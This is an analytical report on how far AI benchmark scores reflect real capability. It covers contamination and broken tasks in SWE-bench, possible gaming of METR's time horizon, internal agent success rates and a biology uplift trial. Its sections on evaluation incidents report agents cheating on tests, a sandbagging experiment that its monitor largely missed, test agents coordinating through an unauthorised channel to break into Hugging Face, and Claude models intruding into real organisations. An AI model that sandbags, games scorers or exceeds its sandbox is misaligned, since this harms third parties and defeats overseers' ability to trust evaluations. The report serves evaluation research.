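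The argument applies differently to dangerous-capability evaluations. A higher score on a hacking test means more danger, so a developer claiming a safety improvement would have to point to a lower score, which it could get, for example, by training the model to refuse. A score lowered this way reflects better safeguards if the refusals are hard to get around, but it is poor evidence that the model has lost the ability.

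### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a capability test becoming a target is SWE-bench Verified. It began as SWE-bench, released in 2023, which contains real bugs that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. It passes if the new code satisfies two hidden sets of tests, one checking that the bug is gone and the other that everything else still works.

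Some of the tasks were unfair because the hidden tests demanded one particular solution or the report was too vague. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three independent reviewers for each, and kept 500. It wanted to measure how well models could do software engineering on their own, and its Preparedness Framework relies on tracking and forecasting that ability.

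SWE-bench Verified then became a standard way to compare models across the industry, and developers routinely announced their scores with new releases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, ended the company's own use of the test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

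OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a second team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

| Fault in the problem | Share of the 138 audited | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
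| Tests check for functions that the problem never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the instructions, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so a best score of 80.9% left very little room for further honest progress. Because the audit looked only at problems that o3 had trouble with, it was well suited to finding tests that fail correct work but likely to miss tests that pass bad work.

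Contamination was a separate finding. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points on the full test. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the instructions don't explicitly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software introduced this parameter in version 4.1.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach to draw out memorized material. All three models could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the text of a problem and its fix from little more than an identification number.

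This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the material. OpenAI also concluded that gains on the test increasingly reflect how much of it was in a model's training data, which goes further than the evidence it published. That evidence shows that models recalled some problems, but not how many points the recall added or whether newer models benefited from it more than older ones. The model that recalled `edit_only` had an unfair advantage on the test, but it would have the same advantage in real work on that software, because knowing what a popular piece of software contains is part of a programmer's skill.

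### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its 731 public tasks are harder and cover four programming languages instead of one. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had also adopted it for its public dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

The best score on the new test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of the test. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each of these tasks before a researcher made the final decision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it.

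If broken tasks were impossible, no model could have reached 80.3%. The scores therefore show that models passed many tasks the reviewers considered broken.

| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Highest possible score on the other tasks alone | Least that broken tasks contributed to 80.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 (27.4%) | 72.6% | 7.7 points |
| Software engineers | 249 (34.1%) | 65.9% | 14.4 points |

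Some of these passes are easy to explain because the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks according to the agents, or 9.4% according to the engineers. Even if the best model passed all of those tasks, at least four or five points of its score must have come from tasks with misleading instructions, unstated requirements or overly strict tests. The model may have guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have already known what they required.

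In its February announcement, OpenAI said it had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but that it was rarer and milder than before and no model could reproduce a complete solution word for word. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already removed the test from its rankings because some models were getting the answers by copying fixes from the projects' version histories.

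We can't reliably tell how much of the 57-point rise came from better engineering, training on similar tasks or faults in the test. A fault that affected every model equally would shift all the scores by the same amount, so it wouldn't contribute to the rise. But faults that only newer models can exploit would add to it. Finding a fix in a version history, for example, takes the kind of skill that newer models have more of.

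AISI found that raising the token limit on SWE-bench Pro added only 0.3 points. The broken tasks identified in these audits may be part of the reason, since extra compute doesn't help a model meet a requirement it can't discover.

### Was the time horizon gamed?

METR's time horizon also began as a way to track a dangerous capability and became a public ranking. The Indian Express reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo one another's scores. Such rivalry gives companies a motive to game the measure, but it is weak evidence that they have done so, because a company can also compete by building a more capable model.

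*How to game the METR plot*, the December 2025 post, gives the most specific account of how a company could game the measure. It counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. METR had published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and most in this range were capture-the-flag security contests or machine-learning problems. A company could pay contractors to write more tasks of both kinds, train its model on them, and expect the model's measured time horizon to rise.

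The post's example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of one- to two-hour tasks but on none of the two- to four-hour tasks. There were only six of these longer tasks, mostly security contests, so each accounted for 17 percentage points of the success rate. Those failures helped keep the model's horizon just under an hour. The author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cyber-attacks for safety reasons. If so, that precaution partly explains the model's short horizon.

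A small gain in accuracy can also produce a large gain in the time horizon. One commenter calculated that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 66%, 70% and 75% of the original suite. Their horizons were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. The five-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, equivalent to eight or nine tasks if all counted equally, doubled the horizon. A company that gained those tasks through targeted practice would appear to have made about seven months' progress at METR's long-run rate since 2019, or three to four months' at the faster rate since 2024.

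Several replies weakened the post's statistical criticisms. The author had suspected that METR's S-shaped curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replaced the curve with a deliberately crude alternative and still got an exponential. The employee attributed this to task lengths being spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rising at a steady rate. Another reader compared Opus 4.5's results by task length and found that its biggest gain over the trend was on tasks of 8 to 16 hours, outside the range of the 14 tasks.

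The author accepted much of this but was more concerned that the tasks' topics match the companies' priorities. OpenAI had openly said that it was improving its Codex models at security contests and machine learning. But the author explicitly did not accuse companies of targeting METR's chart, and said they probably had other reasons to train for these skills. The post shows that gaming was possible but does not establish whether anyone did it.

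Evidence that a developer had trained on METR's tasks could include a model reciting a private task, training records that contain METR's material, or scores that drop on tasks the developer couldn't have seen. Without training records, outsiders can't confirm Witkin's claim in Transformer that companies train specifically for other benchmarks of this kind.

METR compared models' time horizons with and without its public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons barely changed, although the 80% horizons of many recent models fell somewhat. This is some evidence that memorised answers did not produce the whole trend.

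The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon depended heavily on the public AI research tasks. On four of those five tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, compared with 86% to 100% for Opus 4.6. Memorisation could explain the jump, but so could practice on similar tasks or greater general skill. Anthropic denies training on the tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation tasks. That broader performance favours real skill over memorisation, whether or not the skill came from targeted practice.

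In a stricter check, the HCAST contributor kept only the fully private HCAST tasks, which delayed the forecast date for AI systems to complete month-long tasks to 2039. METR's researchers replied that this left 32 of 170 tasks and no usable data on models before GPT-4, which made the trend's margin of error about seven times wider. When the contributor added back the very short tasks, which METR had also kept private, the forecast date moved to mid-2030, about half a year later than with the full suite.

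Even when tasks are private, a company that knows their topics can train a model on similar ones. The evidence is therefore fairly good that memorisation isn't widespread, but much weaker that models haven't been trained for the same kinds of work.

### When practice creates the danger

Training a model on thousands of security contests to raise its score may also make it better at hacking, whereas a student who memorises the answers to a chemistry exam gets a higher mark without learning any chemistry. If the model did improve, the higher score would be accurate and the training would have made the model more dangerous, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the score because the developer had "trained for the test".

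Competition over dangerous-capability scores is worse than competition over most benchmarks because training to raise the scores can make a model more dangerous. If Anthropic did hold back from training Claude 3.7 Sonnet on cyber-attacks, that restraint counted against it in a public ranking by time horizon. The same applies to AI research tasks, where practice could bring a model closer to automating the work that METR wants to monitor.

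Evaluators have good reasons to train models on dangerous tasks. METR asks developers not to train on its AI research tasks, except for work on dangerous-capability evaluations, including elicitation. A developer might train an internal copy of a model to learn what a thief or a determined user could get it to do. This differs from training a product on the same tasks only in that the developer doesn't release the result.

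New tasks can help evaluators tell whether a model's score reflects ability or memorised answers. They would write some that closely resemble the old tasks and others that require the same ability in an unfamiliar form.

| What the model gained from training | Old tasks | New tasks of the same kind | New tasks in an unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | High | Low | Low |
| Skill at one kind of task | High | High | Low |
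| Broad ability | High | High | High |

The model in the middle row is still dangerous if the kind of task it has mastered is an attack that criminals use. A developer could fairly say that the model isn't a good hacker in general, but the model would still need safeguards against that attack.

A lower score on new tasks doesn't prove that a model memorised the old ones, because the new tasks may be harder. Models that scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified did much worse on SWE-bench Pro at first, but the designers had made Pro harder on purpose. Evaluators can correct for difficulty by giving both sets of tasks to a model that finished training before the old tasks existed. The figures in this example are invented.

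| Model | Old tasks | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 38% |
| Newer model | 70% | 50% |

The older model's results suggest that the fresh tasks are only slightly harder. The newer model leads by 30 points on the old tasks and 12 on the fresh ones, so 18 points of its lead seem to depend on the old tasks.

A comparison like this needs many tasks. Assuming independent results, the 95% margin around those 18 points would be about 30 points in either direction with 40 tasks in each set, and about 13 with 200. Giving both models the same tasks should narrow the margin somewhat, but a handful of long tasks would be too few to settle the question for the abilities that matter most.

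METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 was an imperfect test of whether memorised answers had inflated the newest models' scores. If they had, adding 73 tasks should have tended to lower those models' time horizons, but the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. The result is weaker evidence against practice than against memorisation, because METR took the additional tasks from HCAST, whose topics were already public, and developers could have trained models on similar tasks. The additional tasks may also have differed in difficulty from the original ones, which would make the two sets of scores harder to compare.

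Cyber-attack tests allow a stronger check because new flaws keep appearing in real software. The two previously unknown flaws that Astra found during OpenAI's replacement test can't have been in its training data. The discovery can't show whether Astra's skill comes from broad ability or heavy practice on similar software, but the owners of that software face the same danger either way.

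## How well scores predict performance outside the test

Even when a model solves unpublished tasks that it could not have memorised, it can do worse in real use than its score suggests, because the test tasks may differ from real work. Researchers can check this by comparing scores with results from outside the test. Such results are scarce for dangerous capabilities, since researchers cannot let a model attack working hospitals to see how often it succeeds. They therefore rely on indirect comparisons, and the easiest is with another test.

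### Whether tests of the same ability agree

Two tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order. Desai and colleagues checked this with 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and ranked 53 models on each benchmark. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

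Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly, so a developer could look good or bad on "bias" depending on which test it reported. The choice is often poor, because the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model is frequently the one whose rankings resembled those of reasoning tests.

Capability benchmarks agreed with each other more, but they didn't distinguish between the abilities they were named for. Two reasoning tests agreed about as strongly as a reasoning test and a knowledge test did. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring method agreed more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept.

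This matters when a developer claims that a model is generally strong but weak in one dangerous area. Suppose a company removes virology papers from its training data and reports a low score on a virology test. The claim holds only if the test separates knowledge of virology from general ability and from skill at multiple-choice questions. Desai and colleagues left out tests that take more than one exchange with the model, so their results don't cover METR's suite or AISI's simulated networks. There is less evidence on whether results from those tests agree with others, and it is mixed. METR and AISI estimate similar doubling times for the cyber horizon, but some models ranked differently on AISI's puzzles than on its simulated networks.

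Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, asked a similar question about benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. He used 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard, including four that imitate such work, and 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting for how long it reasons) that had scores on all 12. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and a single general factor explained most of the differences between models. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor.

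Zhu then tested in two ways whether the professional benchmarks measure something the others don't, and got opposite answers. After he removed the effect of release date, the four professional benchmarks did not form a separate group. But when he hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using three factors predicted the professional benchmarks better than using one factor. The gain was small, about 0.04 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1, and it reversed when he used a different family of prediction methods. Three factors also predicted the eight academic benchmarks better, so the extra information wasn't specific to professional work.

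A forecaster can conclude from this that a model's scores on most tests are a good guide to its score on one more. This is much weaker evidence about performance at work, because the outcome Zhu predicts is always another benchmark from the same leaderboard. If all 12 benchmarks leave out the same difficulties, their scores can correlate perfectly and still mispredict how the model performs at work.

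### What the tests leave out

METR has listed some of these difficulties, and Witkin quotes the list in his critique. A program can score every task in METR's original suite, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working with or against another agent. Few require the model to conserve a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes. Each difference probably makes the tests easier than real work of the same length.

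Progress can also be faster on work that a program can check than on other work. METR raised this concern about its own finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) add that developers sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications.

None of this shows how large the gap is. Measuring it requires recording what agents do with tasks that weren't designed as tests.

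### What OpenAI's staff gave their agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers research tasks that the company's staff gave to its agents. It groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. Between March and October, the estimated share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

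For the threat of automated AI research, these figures have an advantage over any test suite because the tasks are actual AI research. They are also less controlled, since OpenAI's staff delegate different tasks each month, while METR gives every model the same ones. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

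The choice of tasks could greatly affect the overall success rate, because success varies widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of monitoring and software tasks one month, then 70% monitoring and 30% software the next, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to 63% even though the agents hadn't improved at either.

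Delegation can also push the figure down. As researchers come to trust the agents, they may hand over harder problems that they used to keep for themselves, and success would then rise more slowly than ability. The published numbers don't show which effect is stronger. Success also varies by category. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* lists success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

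An agent may still be useful on a task it doesn't finish on its own. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI said in the September edition of the report that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour jobs. In such a case the researcher might have redone the work, or she might have corrected one setting and saved five hours. A measure of unaided success counts both as failures. That measure is right for a system that has escaped its developer's control, because nobody is there to correct it, but it is too strict for misuse, because a criminal can make the same small corrections as a researcher.

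The researchers seem to value the help more than one would expect from a 46% success rate. Infobae reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI defines its High threshold for self-improvement by a very similar comparison, and it judged that GPT-6 Astra had not reached that threshold. The poll doesn't prove that a newer model has reached it, because it records only the preferences of 28 people, and its engineer is merely mid-career, while the one in the framework is also "highly performant". Still, the mismatch between the staff's answers and the formal classification is awkward for OpenAI.

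### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam converted the internal records into time horizons and compared them with the benchmarks. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for research work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure covers a single period and comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

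Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations. Among the models that METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam uses this relation to predict a newer model's horizon from its score on the index. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

| | OpenAI | Google |
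|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in internal work | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Benchmark prediction divided by that figure | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark prediction this implies (arithmetic) | about 8.8 hours | about 6.2 hours |

No one has measured an 80% horizon of 8.8 hours on METR's original suite. The longest on the chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Dividing 4 hours by OpenAI's 16 minutes gives a ratio of 15 instead of 33. OpenAI's recent models are stronger than Mythos Preview, so the true ratio on that suite is probably higher than 15. But much of the published gap depends on a relation that may not hold for models beyond those METR tested.

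The two sides also measure task length differently. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the problem, whereas an OpenAI researcher estimating a task's length presumably has in mind a colleague who knows the code. Naam says that, by METR's own estimate, newcomers could take up to ten times as long. If the full factor applied, 16 minutes of work by an OpenAI insider would be 160 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to 3.3-fold. Google's would shrink from 41-fold to 4.1-fold.

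This factor reflects a real difference, though, because an agent that replaces employees has to match them at work they already know well. Forecasts of how soon AI could automate a laboratory should therefore use the time an insider takes. An attacker who breaks into an unfamiliar network is a newcomer, as is the human expert whose time AISI estimates for its ranges, so METR's times are the closer measure for that threat.

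Flawed requests are another reason for caution. Real instructions can be ambiguous or impossible to carry out, and agents' tools can break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, and says the size of the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions. But an 80% horizon is unusually sensitive to that adjustment. If 15% of requests can't succeed whatever the agent does, it has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, an 80% success rate corresponds to tasks that take humans 27 minutes, and a 94% rate to tasks that take them about two and a half minutes. The same share of flawed requests would cut the 50% horizon by only about half.

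### Whether the gap is growing

More importantly, Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, benchmark trends are a poor guide even to the pace of change. But if both horizons grow at the same rate, a 33-fold gap is only a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months.

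OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The horizons below come from placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a curve of the type METR uses through each month's two points.

| Month, 2026 | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | 50% horizon (arithmetic) | 80% horizon (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
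| October | 46% | 35% | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon in these figures grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. In the same data, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and limited the growth of the 80% horizon.

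The calculation uses only two data points per month, and the 80% values lie far below the task lengths it uses. It would be better to fit OpenAI's results on shorter tasks as well. The October value matches Naam's 16 minutes only by coincidence, because he adjusted the success rates upward and this calculation doesn't. But the calculation is enough to show that "real-world progress is slow" depends on the success rate one picks, since agents are still unreliable at short tasks but are quickly getting better at long ones.

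The relevant success rate depends on the threat. A company that wants to leave its research to agents needs reliability, so it should be assessed with the 80% horizon. An attacker who can try again after a failure may need only a 50% success rate, or much less. Naam has good grounds for saying that forecasters shouldn't read an 80% benchmark horizon as the length of research task that agents reliably finish at an AI company, but his data don't justify dividing a cyber horizon by 33.

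Newsroom America notes that OpenAI reported weaker performance on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what the difference means. Part of the dispute is whether models lack the missing ability or the tests never required it.

### Work that people have to judge

In a study published in March 2026, METR asked open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR corrected for inconsistency in their decisions. If that proportion held for a model that scored 80%, only about 40% of its attempts would be ready to use.

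METR doesn't treat this finding as a fixed limit on ability. Human programmers can revise a rejected fix after reading the comments, but the agents had no such chance. The models tested also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The finding concerns how much a passed test shows about the quality of code, and it applies best to code that has to last. An attack program can be badly written and impossible to maintain, as long as it works once. For that purpose, the automatic check may be a more accurate measure than the maintainer's judgment.

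AI research is different because much of it consists of deciding what is worth doing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published results that included tasks requiring this kind of judgment alongside the longer software tasks of the new suite. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

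Accounts of the design task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's own wording is the better guide, and it describes models that have improved to about the minimum standard. Both statements could be true if a design can meet that standard without being one that METR would run.

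Either way, the models did worse here than their coding results would suggest, so a long time horizon for software isn't good evidence of research judgement. It is hard to say how much worse, because success on a coding task is clearly defined, while a score for an evaluation design depends on what METR's staff consider a good evaluation. Another group might prefer different designs. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish, and the title of the update says that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure".

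Adding tasks that need judgement makes a suite resemble research more closely, but it also makes the scores less repeatable and harder to compare between laboratories. Judgement, the ability that would matter most for automated research, therefore has the weakest reference benchmark. OpenAI's interviews provide a little independent evidence about it. Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for Astra's initial training credited people with all the central ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with identifying key insights.

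### Knowing biology and doing it

The comparisons so far concern work done on a computer. The gap between test and threat is wider in biology, because the threat also involves a person and a laboratory. A company that reports expert-level scores on written questions has tested the model alone, whereas the threat model concerns a novice who uses the model to do hands-on work.

Models outscored human experts on some written tests in 2025. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, reached 93%, against 81.2% for experts, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. The same index lists much weaker results on tasks closer to research. The best systems scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics papers, and the best score on PaperArena, another test of research work, was 38.8%, against 83.5% for experts with doctorates. The comparison with experts is more informative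 than the low scores alone, which could reflect harder tests. Models led experts by about 12 points on GPQA and trailed them by about 45 on PaperArena.

Very few studies test whether the knowledge a model shows in an evaluation helps anyone in practice. Even in medicine, where researchers have the money and incentive to find out, a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data.

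Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this question for dangerous biology in a randomised laboratory trial. They assigned 153 novices to work through a series of tasks modelled on virus research, either with help from mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, a difference of one person. With so few successes, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI help raised the completion rate from 6.6% to more than 20%. It is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

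The individual tasks in the series are more informative because many more people completed one of them than completed them all. Hong and colleagues pooled these results and estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because that interval includes both a reduction in success and a large increase, regulators can't use the headline result to rule out a serious danger or the 1.4 estimate to show that one already exists.

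Strong scores on knowledge tests did not bring a correspondingly large gain in the laboratory, at least for the models and people studied. Possible reasons are that novices don't know what to ask, that they fail to recognise wrong answers, and that some of the difficulty is manual. These reasons have different implications for better models, which could learn to ask novices the right questions but could not give them manual skill.

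The trial can't show that OpenAI is wrong to keep treating its models as High, because the models tested are more than a year older than Astra, whose biology scores led to that decision. It does weaken one inference behind the decision, that a model able to give expert-level answers can meaningfully help novices. OpenAI therefore needs to support that inference with evidence other than more written questions.

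### When the test reached the real world

In every comparison so far, models looked better on the artificial task than on the real one. In cybersecurity, there is a case of the opposite. AISI cautioned that success on its undefended ranges did not establish that a model could attack well-defended systems. Then, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that the attack lasted several days and involved hundreds of agents, which coordinated through an unauthorised channel. Nobody had assigned them the company as a target, and they seem to have been trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Designers of cyber ranges plant a path into the network, but nobody had done so here.

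Discounting the range results because the ranges lack defenders would have been a mistake in this case. The attack also showed how standard tests can understate a threat. AISI's published runs on The Last Ones give a model a fixed budget and count what it achieves in one attempt. Hundreds of agents working together for days have far more computing power, can divide up the work and can share what they find. A score from single runs doesn't predict what such a group can do and may greatly underestimate it.

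The incident is less useful for converting a score into a real-world success rate. An evaluator who wanted to match a 60% completion rate on a range to a success rate against real companies would need to know how many companies the models attacked without success, and how well each one defended itself. A single intrusion doesn't show how many attempts were made. Even a list of several intrusions would overstate how often attacks work, because people are more likely to hear about successful intrusions than failed ones.

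It is still the strongest kind of evidence that an ability exists. Astra's discovery of previously unknown flaws in V8, the browser software, is the same kind of evidence, because people really use V8. A developer that has seen either can no longer argue that its model can hack only puzzles, whatever the average score on a defended range.

The comparisons therefore support claims of different kinds.

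| Comparison | Claim it supports | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model rankings across benchmarks | A model that does well on most tests will probably do well on the next | Whether a test isolates one dangerous ability |
| OpenAI's internal tasks | Agents finish more of the research work they receive than they did in March 2026 | How much of the rise comes from the choice of tasks |
| Naam's internal horizons | A benchmark's 80% horizon overstates what agents reliably finish at these two companies | How large the gap is on a common clock, and for other kinds of work |
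| METR's maintainer reviews and judgement tasks | Passing an automatic check overstates how much work people would accept | Whether this matters for attacks, which need to work only once |
| The biology trial | Models of mid-2025 did not give novices a very large advantage in the laboratory | Whether they gave a moderate one, and what newer models do |
| The Hugging Face intrusion | AI agents can break into a real company's systems | How often they would succeed, and against which defences |

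## How evaluators try to keep tests valid

Evaluators can prevent many validity problems, such as leaked answers, unnoticed cheating and scores that depend on one scaffold, but they can't test a model by letting it attack a working hospital. Most of the remedies require money or staff time, and some make new results harder to compare with old ones.

### Private and fresh tasks

Keeping tasks private protects against contamination, since a model can't memorise an answer that never entered its training data. The evidence on how much contamination matters is mixed. Models had clearly memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, but leaving out METR's public tasks barely changed most models' 50% time horizons.

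Keeping test tasks private makes their faults harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect them. The tasks also become less private with use, because every run sends the task to the developer's servers unless the evaluator holds a copy of the model. The evaluator then has to trust the developer not to train on it.

Keeping test tasks private doesn't stop developers from training models on similar ones. Kapoor and colleagues, in their 2026 work on open-world evaluations, point out that the tasks developers use for training increasingly resemble benchmarks, and that leading platforms for running evaluations are also used for training.

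Regular replacement limits the damage from leaks and lets evaluators add harder tasks. It is easiest in cybersecurity, where evaluators can draw on newly disclosed flaws, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Long tasks that need human completion times are much more expensive to replace. Lee estimates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, so timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would cost $480,000, excluding the cost of writing and checking the tasks.

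### What a correction does to old scores

A repaired test measures ability better, but its scores no longer mean the same thing as earlier ones. Suppose engineers discover that 8 of the 40 networks in the invented hospital test leave the secret code in an open folder. An older model passed all 8 of these and 8 of the other 32. The engineers hide the codes, test a new model, and then rerun the older model on the repaired test.

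| | Original test | Repaired test | The 32 unchanged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 16 of 40 (40%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| New model | not run | 18 of 40 (45%) | 14 of 32 (44%) |

Comparing the older model's published 40% with the new model's 45% would show a gain of 5 points, but the real gain on the repaired test is 22.5 points. Removing impossible tasks would instead exaggerate progress, because every later score would rise even if models hadn't improved.

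Running the older models again solves the problem when they are still available. But developers withdraw old models, and METR carried over its earlier estimates for the three oldest models when it changed task suites. The next best option is to compare models on the unchanged tasks alone. This works only if the evaluator kept the result of every task, and using fewer tasks widens the margin of error.

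A developer deciding whether to release one model doesn't need the old series of scores and should use the repaired test, but it also has to reconsider its threshold. If it chose 60% when eight of the tasks were too easy, 60% is now much harder to reach, and a more dangerous model could score below it.

### Reading the run records

Evaluators can review the records of runs to find cheating, broken tasks and refusals that a pass rate doesn't show. CAISI, METR and AISI all found cheating this way. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits automated review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases. Automation makes this review practical, but evaluators then need to know how much the automated reviewer misses.

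Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these runs in August 2026 while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

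Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Rediscovering all four incidents is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from evaluations built by a single partner, so the result is weak evidence of how well the search detects other kinds of incident. Claude was also reviewing records of Claude's own behaviour, so it may have shared some blind spots with the models it was checking.

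Evaluators can measure how often a reviewer misses cheating by planting known cases of it in the records. OpenAI's sandbagging experiment with Astra was a test of this kind, and its monitor missed most of the covert cases. If the miss rate is unknown, a review that finds no cheating could mean either that the model didn't cheat or that the reviewer failed to notice.

Reviews after the fact also come too late to stop an agent from doing damage. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second agent that watches the run and flags anomalies as they happen. This second agent could end a run that had reached the open internet, although it can make mistakes too.

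### Several scaffolds and budgets

Testing a model in several setups makes evaluators less likely to miss an ability because of a poor scaffold or small budget. AISI's results with larger token limits strongly support varying the budget. The case for trying many competent scaffolds is weaker, since METR's own scaffolds did about as well as commercial ones.

Testing three scaffolds at three budgets, with ten attempts at each combination, takes 90 runs. At the earlier price of $85 for a full-length run on AISI's simulated company network, those runs would cost less than $8,000. Staff time is likely to limit testing more than money does, especially for an outside evaluator with three days to test a model.

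Choosing the best result from nine combinations partly selects for luck, as choosing the best checkpoint does, so the evaluator should rerun the winning setup and report the new result.

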